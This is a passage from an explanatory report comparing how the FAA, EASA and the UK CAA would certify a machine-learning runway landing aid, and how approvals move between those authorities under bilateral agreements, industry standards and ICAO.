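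For the model, the FAA and NASA are exploring a framework called Overarching Properties, under which an applicant would have to argue that the system has three properties. "Intent" means the stated behaviour is what the aircraft needs. "Correctness" means the system behaves as stated. "Innocuity" means anything in the system that the stated behaviour doesn't require does no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. If most of the runways in the training images have a row of hangars on the left, the model may come to rely on them. It could then pass every test but fail at an airport that has demolished its hangars. A reviewer can find and remove unjustified code, but nobody could pick out and remove the weights that respond to hangars.

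The FAA is also studying runtime assurance, in which a second system monitors the first and takes over or limits its output if something goes wrong. The satellite check on the landing aid is a simple version. Among other questions, the FAA wants to answer why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the primary system. The maker could reply that the satellite position is accurate enough to catch a large error but not to guide a landing. But if the maker also advertises the aid for places where satellite signals are unreliable, the check may be unavailable when the pilot needs it.

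### Starting with lower-risk uses

The FAA's preference for starting small could affect the landing aid more than any other part of the roadmap. It suggests that AI might begin with functions whose failure would have only minor effects, which usually means assurance level D. EASA's initial limit for supervised learning is one step higher, at level C. The maker's daylight aid might therefore fall within EASA's limit but still be more ambitious than the FAA would like for an early project.

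The FAA has not set a fixed limit, so the maker could still present its case. It could also follow the FAA's advice to gain experience in experimental aircraft or small drones, where the required level of safety is lower. But success on a drone wouldn't prove that the aid is safe in an airliner, where the approach is faster and the runway appears at different angles.

### Learned AI and learning AI

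The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which continues to adapt. The landing aid is learned AI, because the maker froze its model before delivery. The CAA makes the same distinction but calls the two modes "frozen" and "online learning". The FAA avoids "online" because people might take it to mean an internet connection.

An authority can examine and approve a fixed version of a learned system. A learning system keeps changing in service, so the authority can't examine next month's version in advance. The FAA would have to assess the learning process itself, and says this may require new regulations, with active monitoring or recurrent certification.

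The CAA and the FAA both put learned AI first. The CAA considers the industry's current emphasis on frozen systems reasonable, because it is easier to show that a predictable system is safe. In 2024, the FAA thought harmonised methods for highly critical learned AI might be possible in three to five years (2027 to 2029). It expected learning AI to remain exploratory for more than three years.

Freezing a model makes it repeatable but not necessarily reliable. The landing aid will give the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same image, but a slightly different image can still produce a wrong answer.

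### Treating AI as a tool

The FAA tells developers to treat AI "as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". It says AI can do the work of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot. It also avoids writing about trust in AI, although trust is central to the CAA's principles and trustworthiness to EASA's.

The FAA has two safety reasons for avoiding language that treats AI as a person. If people talk about AI as a colleague, they may lose track of who is responsible for it. The FAA says that when automation takes over a person's task, responsibility moves from the operator to the system's designer, and never to the AI. Pilots might also expect the system to fail as a person would. A vision model might fail to recognise a runway because its markings had been repainted in an unfamiliar style, a mistake an experienced pilot is unlikely to make.

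EASA's proposed Issue 03 drops the phrase "human-AI teaming", but the CAA aimed for "intelligent human-machine teaming" in its 2024 strategy. The CAA differs even more from the FAA in one example in its trust principles, about automated air traffic management (ATM), which describes procedures that could allocate accountability for a hazardous incident to "the ATM system itself". The FAA rules this out because it says AI is not accountable for anything.

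The disagreement is partly about wording, since all three authorities want pilots to understand what a system can do, but it also affects the evidence a maker needs. EASA has written specific objectives for communication between people and AI. The FAA would treat most such problems as ordinary human-factors issues, unless AI introduces risks that other automation does not. The landing aid's maker can satisfy both with a pilot's manual that plainly describes the device's modes and likely malfunctions, and it can leave words such as "teammate" out of its application.

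### How the FAA handles projects now

The FAA uses project-specific issue papers, in which it and the applicant record a problem and agree how to resolve it. The final criteria can become special conditions, which inform later projects. Issue papers often contain commercial secrets, so the FAA doesn't normally publish them, and other companies may learn little until the FAA publishes special conditions.

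The 2024 schedule listed more general documents. The FAA planned to draft a policy statement by the end of that year, telling applicants to disclose their use of AI and to discuss a certification path early. A separate memo would list points for discussion. The FAA planned position papers on particular uses for early 2026 and gave no date for advisory circulars, which would contain more settled guidance. These dates were only targets and have all passed, so the maker should ask which documents the FAA has issued and whether it has updated the roadmap.

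The roadmap also refers to a 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The FAA's power to certify the landing aid never depended on that order.

### Detailed rules now or later

EASA published detailed expectations early, so a company can design its data collection around known objectives before it starts filming runways. In 2022, the FAA's research advisory committee asked for clearer direction to reduce uncertainty in the industry. The FAA acknowledges that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps products off the market.

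The FAA argues against prescribing evidence too soon. It says AI varies so much that requiring one type of evidence for every application may be neither workable nor appropriate. It wants companies and its own staff to learn from real projects first. The CAA also favours an incremental approach, although Hillier says AI-specific guidance is needed to reduce uncertainty for innovators.

The FAA's argument is strong against binding rules. EASA has admitted that current technology may not meet some of its objectives, and a law that required the impossible would keep products out of service. The argument is weaker against EASA's concept papers, because EASA can revise them and applicants can propose other methods. A small company may not be able to afford to defend an alternative, so even non-binding guidance can become hard to avoid, but the company would probably struggle more if it had to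 negotiate all its evidence from the beginning. Detailed guidance that EASA can still change is therefore the more useful starting point for the landing aid's maker.

### Common mistakes

Some mistakes are easy to make when an applicant moves between the three authorities:

- Treating a strategy as a compliance method. A table showing how the aid meets the CAA's five principles might help a discussion, but it does not show that the aid meets an airworthiness requirement.
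- Waiting for the CAA's 2027 guidance before making contact. The existing rules already apply, and early discussions may reveal a problem that takes a year to fix.
- Copying an EASA Level into a UK application without describing who does what. The CAA's numbers mean different things.
- Telling the FAA only about AI on board the aircraft. Its planned policy also covers AI that applicants use to prepare documents, and the company remains responsible for any errors in them.
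- Retraining the model and assuming that the approval still applies. The FAA expects safety assurance for each new version, so frequent updates could become expensive.

### The three approaches compared

| | EASA | CAA | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | AI Levels 1A to 3B, alongside assurance levels | A general automation scale from 0 to 5, with no evidence requirements attached | No AI levels. Learned or learning AI, alongside assurance levels |
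| Evidence | Detailed objectives for data, training, testing and explanation | Existing rules and five broad principles | Existing rules, with criteria for each project in issue papers and special conditions |
| Human role | The user's authority helps set the AI Level, and some Levels bring extra human-factors objectives | Human factors are central, and the strategy speaks of "human-machine teaming" | AI is a tool, and the designer is responsible for it |
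| In-service learning | The current proposal does not permit it | No settled method. The CAA supports the present focus on frozen models | A research topic that may need new regulations |
| Timetable | Comments on the first draft rules closed in March 2026. As of September, the second draft had not appeared | Initial guidance due in early 2027 | Draft policy planned for late 2024 and position papers for early 2026. No date for advisory circulars |

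## Getting one authority's approval accepted by another

Suppose EASA has approved the landing aid and British airlines with the same type of aircraft want to install it. Annex 30 of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the main post-Brexit treaty between the UK and the EU, determines how much the CAA may check. The CAA and EASA set out the working instructions in their *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, signed in May 2021.

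Some certificates do not need validation. Under acceptance, the second authority recognises the first authority's certificate without any check and does not issue its own. The UK accepts far more from the EU than the EU accepts from the UK.

### From EASA to the CAA

The CAA must accept the landing aid without an application from its maker if EASA classes the aid as a "non-significant" change and the CAA has already certified or validated the aircraft type.

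A change can be major without being significant. The landing aid is probably a major change, because it could affect airworthiness. It would be significant if it altered the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer held. A camera and a display that leave the pilot flying by hand would plausibly be non-significant. EASA decides whether a change is significant for the designs it approves.

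The CAA does not gain a right to check the aid just because it uses ML. If the change requires an update to the aircraft's UK certificate or data sheet, and a novel feature has altered the certification basis, the maker must send the CAA details of how the basis was altered. The CAA would then learn about a special condition on ML, but under the procedures that notice does not trigger a validation.

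If EASA classes the change as significant, the CAA carries out a streamlined validation. It studies the design and the general methods behind the evidence, but leaves the findings of compliance to EASA. It has 20 working days to do this after receiving a complete application or holding any necessary meeting, and 15 more to issue its certificate. The CAA can also tell EASA that a UK requirement is missing from the list, so a separate British rule on training data could affect a European applicant at this stage.

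The CAA has more freedom if the aid is part of a completely new aircraft, because type certificates go through a fuller validation. Annex 30 covers only the aid's design, production and airworthiness, so an airline that wanted to use the aid for approaches in fog could still need separate permission.

### From the CAA to EASA

A company in Bristol with a CAA certificate for the same device would have a harder time. According to EASA's *What UK CAA approved design changes will be subject to technical validation* (2021), EASA does not directly accept British supplemental type certificates or approvals of major changes. These need technical validation, though the two authorities can agree to use the streamlined version for a given project. EASA does accept minor changes and minor repairs.

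The Bristol company applies to EASA through the CAA. The company presents the project at a meeting of up to two days, and EASA chooses a team. EASA then studies the design in more detail and sets its own certification basis. It lists "validation items", the subjects that need more than a general look, and relies on the CAA's findings for everything else. It can also "retain" an item, meaning its own specialists examine the test reports or attend the tests before EASA issues a certificate.

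EASA might have no project-specific items to list for a conventional cockpit display, but ML could give it several. The criteria for listing an item include technology that is new to the authority, familiar technology used in a novel way, and new methods of showing compliance. EASA has already worked on ML projects, so it might not consider the technology new. But a method of showing compliance counts as established only if both authorities have used and accepted it in a similar context. The CAA has not published a method for ML, so EASA would probably want to examine for itself the company's evidence on generalisation.

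The procedures give the company some protection. EASA cannot require more than it would for similar products it has certified. It normally applies the standards in force on the date the CAA used for its certification basis, so EU rules on AI that took effect later would not automatically apply. EASA could still write a special condition. If the authorities disagreed about what an EU requirement means, EASA's interpretation would prevail.

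The company can reduce the risk of a late surprise by asking EASA to validate the aid while the CAA is still certifying it. The authorities may then write a single certification basis that satisfies both sets of rules. This is worth considerable effort for an ML product because the company would learn what data EASA wants before it finishes filming runways.

### The agreements with the United States

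The UK-US arrangement is more reciprocal. Under the *Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness* (FAA and UK CAA, 2021), each authority accepts the other's minor changes and most of its approvals for standard equipment. A new supplemental type certificate from either authority needs an application for the other's approval. If the project involves none of the listed "safety elements", the receiving authority does only administrative work and issues its approval within 35 working days of acknowledging a complete application and receiving any fee.

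New technology, a new method of compliance or a special condition is each enough to trigger a technical validation, and the landing aid could easily involve all three. The receiving authority must limit its review to the relevant elements and justify any examination of the other authority's test reports. Once it has accepted a method, it should normally accept the same method in later projects, so the first ML applicant could make validation easier for the next one.

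The EU and the US have a similar system. The FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement* says the current procedures, Revision 7 with its first amendment, took effect on 10 June 2025. The authorities separate "basic" projects from those that need a fuller review. EASA's *EU/US BASA Safety Emphasis Items (SEI) List for CS-23*, which covers smaller aeroplanes, lists a new special condition as one criterion for the fuller review. For large aeroplanes, EASA also lists multicore processors and the hazard classification of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway. EASA could therefore examine an American landing aid more closely on those grounds even if it didn't use ML.

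| Approval goes from | Usual treatment of a supplemental type certificate | What ML could change |
|---|---|---|
| EASA to the CAA | Acceptance if non-significant, streamlined validation if significant | The maker may have to send details of the novel feature, but acceptance still applies |
| CAA to EASA | Technical validation, or a streamlined one if both agree | EASA may examine the ML evidence itself |
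| CAA to the FAA, or the reverse | Streamlined validation if no safety element applies | New technology or a special condition brings a technical validation |
| EASA to the FAA, or the reverse | A limited process for basic projects | A new special condition brings a fuller review |

### What different evidence would cost

The Bristol company's costs would depend on how the British and European requirements differed. An extra statistical analysis of existing images might take a few weeks, but collecting new test data could cost far more.

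Suppose the CAA accepts the earlier programme of 30,000 failure-free approaches, but EASA asks for the same assurance for wet runways at dusk. Only about 300 of the approaches, or 1%, were in those conditions, so the company needs another 29,700. Ordinary flying would take about 3 million approaches to produce 30,000 in those conditions, so the company would have to seek them out.

A demand to change the model would be worse. The company could replay its recorded approaches through a retrained model, which is cheaper than flying them again, but the replay would count as independent evidence only if the engineers had not used those recordings to correct the model. The company would also have to repeat the checks on the aircraft hardware. If the CAA did not also approve the new version, the company would have to maintain two models and test every later update twice.

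Most of this burden would fall on British companies. A firm in Toulouse with an EASA certificate for a non-significant change could sell the aid in the UK without meeting any extra British evidence requirements, while the Bristol firm would need to satisfy the CAA and then EASA. Unless the UK renegotiated Annex 30, stricter British requirements for ML would not reliably keep less-tested European products out of British aircraft, but they could give British developers a reason to move design work to the EU.

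### What the UK and the EU have discussed

Officials from both sides meet each year in the Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety, which oversees this part of the treaty. At the meeting of 21 November 2024, the CAA and EASA reported that certification of each other's products was going relatively smoothly, with few validation projects because industry demand was low. They had also discussed the unequal arrangements for accepting products (Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety minutes, 2024).

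Changing those arrangements would require a decision by the committee and more work on mutual confidence. The 2021 procedures left an important part of that work undone, because the section on how the UK CAA and EASA would continue to show that they were qualified contained only a placeholder. Three years later, the two authorities were still discussing the need for a way to build confidence.

The UK asked in 2024 for wider cooperation, for example on approvals of aircraft maintenance organisations. Both authorities oversee some of the same organisations, and the UK argued that better coordination would save effort and benefit safety. The EU acknowledged that this might be more efficient, but it was content with the current arrangements and had no safety concerns about them. It said it had no mandate to expand the aviation safety chapter and that any progress would depend on the political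 relationship. The two sides did agree to regular technical meetings on air traffic management.

The following year's minutes, the European Commission's *Fifth meeting of the Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety* (2026), record that officials in Brussels heard on 26 November 2025 that the CAA remained closely aligned with EASA's rules and that the differences were mainly editorial. This is a useful baseline for AI, but the EU had not yet adopted any aviation rules on AI from which the UK could diverge.

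Air traffic management was already more difficult. Technical exchanges on it had been constructive but slower than the authorities had hoped, and the European Commission's minutes mention emerging regulatory divergence. The UK wanted further talks on making the two sides' air traffic services work together, which is a treaty commitment. It also asked again about maintenance, personnel licensing and flight simulators. The Commission noted the proposals and the need to agree matters with the member states. The UK government's page on the *Specialised Committee on Aviation Safety* lists the next meeting for 23 November 2026.

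### Whether the UK should rejoin EASA

If the UK joined EASA's system, it would remove most of the Bristol company's difficulty. The company's certificate would be valid in both the EU and the UK without a second review of its ML evidence. The CAA could also draw on EASA's specialists instead of building the same expertise itself. A state can take part in EASA without joining the EU, as Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland do under separate agreements.

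The main objection to UK participation in EASA is that the UK would have to follow EU aviation safety law without a vote on it. Non-EU participants sit on EASA's management board without a vote and can contribute to technical work, but only EU member states vote on the Commission's detailed rules. If the EU turned EASA's current limits on machine learning into law, the UK could argue against them but would have to apply them. The UK would also pay towards EASA's budget and probably have to accept some role for the EU's court.

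The loss of control matters less for exporters. The Bristol company already has to meet EU requirements to sell in the EU, and the UK has no vote on those now. Membership would impose the same requirements on companies that sell only in Britain, and the CAA would lose the freedom to try a lighter or stricter method. That freedom could be valuable while nobody knows which tests work best for ML, but the CAA has used little of it so far, and the treaty exempts many European products from any evidence the CAA might require.

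The case for rejoining EASA is stronger if only the effect on the landing aid is considered, but any decision would have to cover all of aviation safety, and the EU would have to agree. In the committee meetings of 2024 and 2025, the UK asked for wider cooperation under the existing treaty. The Civil Aviation Bill, the government's main legislation in this field in 2026, would give the CAA more power to write its own rules. That would not prevent a later return to EASA, but it prepares the UK to remain independent.

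### Cooperation between authorities

The UK can also seek common methods through smaller groups. In his February letter to ministers, Hillier named the National Aviation Authorities Network (NAA Network) alongside ICAO and did not mention EASA. The network's members are the authorities of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

The omission may not mean much, since CAA staff attended EASA's AI conference in 2025. The network could still help the landing aid's maker. If the five authorities agreed on how to test a frozen vision model, each would already know the method when validating another's approval. But the network has no EU member, and EASA would not have to accept the method.

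The FAA and EASA made ten commitments at their conference in Chantilly, Virginia, in June 2026. AFM.aero's *Bilateral safety pledge targets simulator and training modernisation* (2026) reports that these include streamlining approval of advanced aviation technologies and sharing more operational data to support rulemaking. The leaders of the two authorities will meet regularly to review progress, according to EASA (2026).

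A promise to streamline approvals gives the FAA and EASA, the two largest authorities, a reason to work out together how much evidence an ML model needs, although it does not settle that question. Regulators from Canada and Brazil joined them at their 2025 conference to discuss a path towards accepting each other's certificates, and EASA (2025) reported that the regulators considered their cooperation particularly critical for new technologies. If the FAA and EASA agreed on a method for ML, the CAA would have strong practical reasons to accept it, even if it had not helped to write it.

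### A common industry standard

An industry standard could help manufacturers sooner than a new treaty could. There is a precedent in conventional airborne software, where DO-178C and its European equivalent, ED-12C, have the same technical content, so a developer can prepare one set of evidence for several authorities.

For ML, the corresponding project is ARP6983/ED-324. SAE International, a US-based standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, are developing it through two joint committees, G-34 and WG-114. The document sets out a process for developing and approving safety-related aviation products that contain ML, both on aircraft and on the ground. The first edition concentrates on supervised models trained before the product enters service, such as the one in the landing aid, rather than systems that keep learning in flight.

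The committees were still drafting the standard in 2025. The maker should ask SAE or EUROCAE for its current status before citing it in a certification plan, because a draft can change and an authority needs a fixed text to recognise.

Even after the standard was published, the CAA, EASA and the FAA would each have to recognise it, probably through AMC or an advisory circular, and could attach conditions. For example, EASA might keep its limit at assurance level C, while the FAA might ask for a lower-risk first use. The maker could still organise its data, training records and tests in the same way for all three, and would have to argue only about the remaining differences. This looks like the most promising route to convergence for a product like the landing aid.

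### What ICAO can and cannot settle

Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, states already recognise the airworthiness certificates of aircraft registered abroad if the certificates were issued under requirements that meet ICAO's minimum standards. A French airliner with the landing aid could therefore fly to Heathrow even if the CAA had never examined the device. The maker needs British approval only to install the aid in UK-registered aircraft.

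States brought several proposals on AI to ICAO's Assembly in 2025. The broadest was working paper 234, *Responsible and Strategic Integration of Artificial Intelligence in International Civil Aviation* (2025), from Singapore and Thailand, with support from Canada, China and South Korea. It proposed that ICAO set up a forum on AI and study how states use and oversee AI, including any gaps in certification. ICAO's expert panels would review the effects on their own fields, and ICAO staff could then draft guidance. The paper's examples of relevant panels included those for safety management and flight operations, but not the airworthiness panel.

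The other two papers have less to do with the landing aid. In working paper 246, Saudi Arabia asked ICAO to adopt principles for using AI in its own work, such as analysing safety data and processing documents. It borrowed the idea of learning assurance and applied it to tools that ICAO might use. In ICAO working paper 375, *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Standardized and Enhanced Aviation Oversight*, the United Arab Emirates proposed a 2026 seminar on how regulators could use AI in oversight, and suggested that participants might discuss creating an ICAO task force on AI.

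States use working papers to make requests of the ICAO Assembly, which records its decisions in resolutions and reports. Even a resolution that granted every request in these three papers would mainly direct ICAO's own work. The resulting studies, principles and perhaps a manual would not oblige the CAA or EASA to accept a particular test of an ML model.

A binding standard goes through a longer process, which usually takes years. Experts draft it, states comment, and ICAO's Council must adopt it by a two-thirds vote. The standard then takes effect unless a majority of states object. States put it into national law, and any state that cannot or will not comply must notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO has not completed this process for the certification of AI.

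An ICAO standard on ML would probably also be too general to settle the maker's arguments with the authorities. Annex 8, which covers airworthiness, sets broad requirements and leaves states to write or adopt the detailed ones. A standard on ML might require each state to check that training data suit a system's intended use, but the CAA, EASA and the FAA would still have to decide how many wet runways the maker needs to film.
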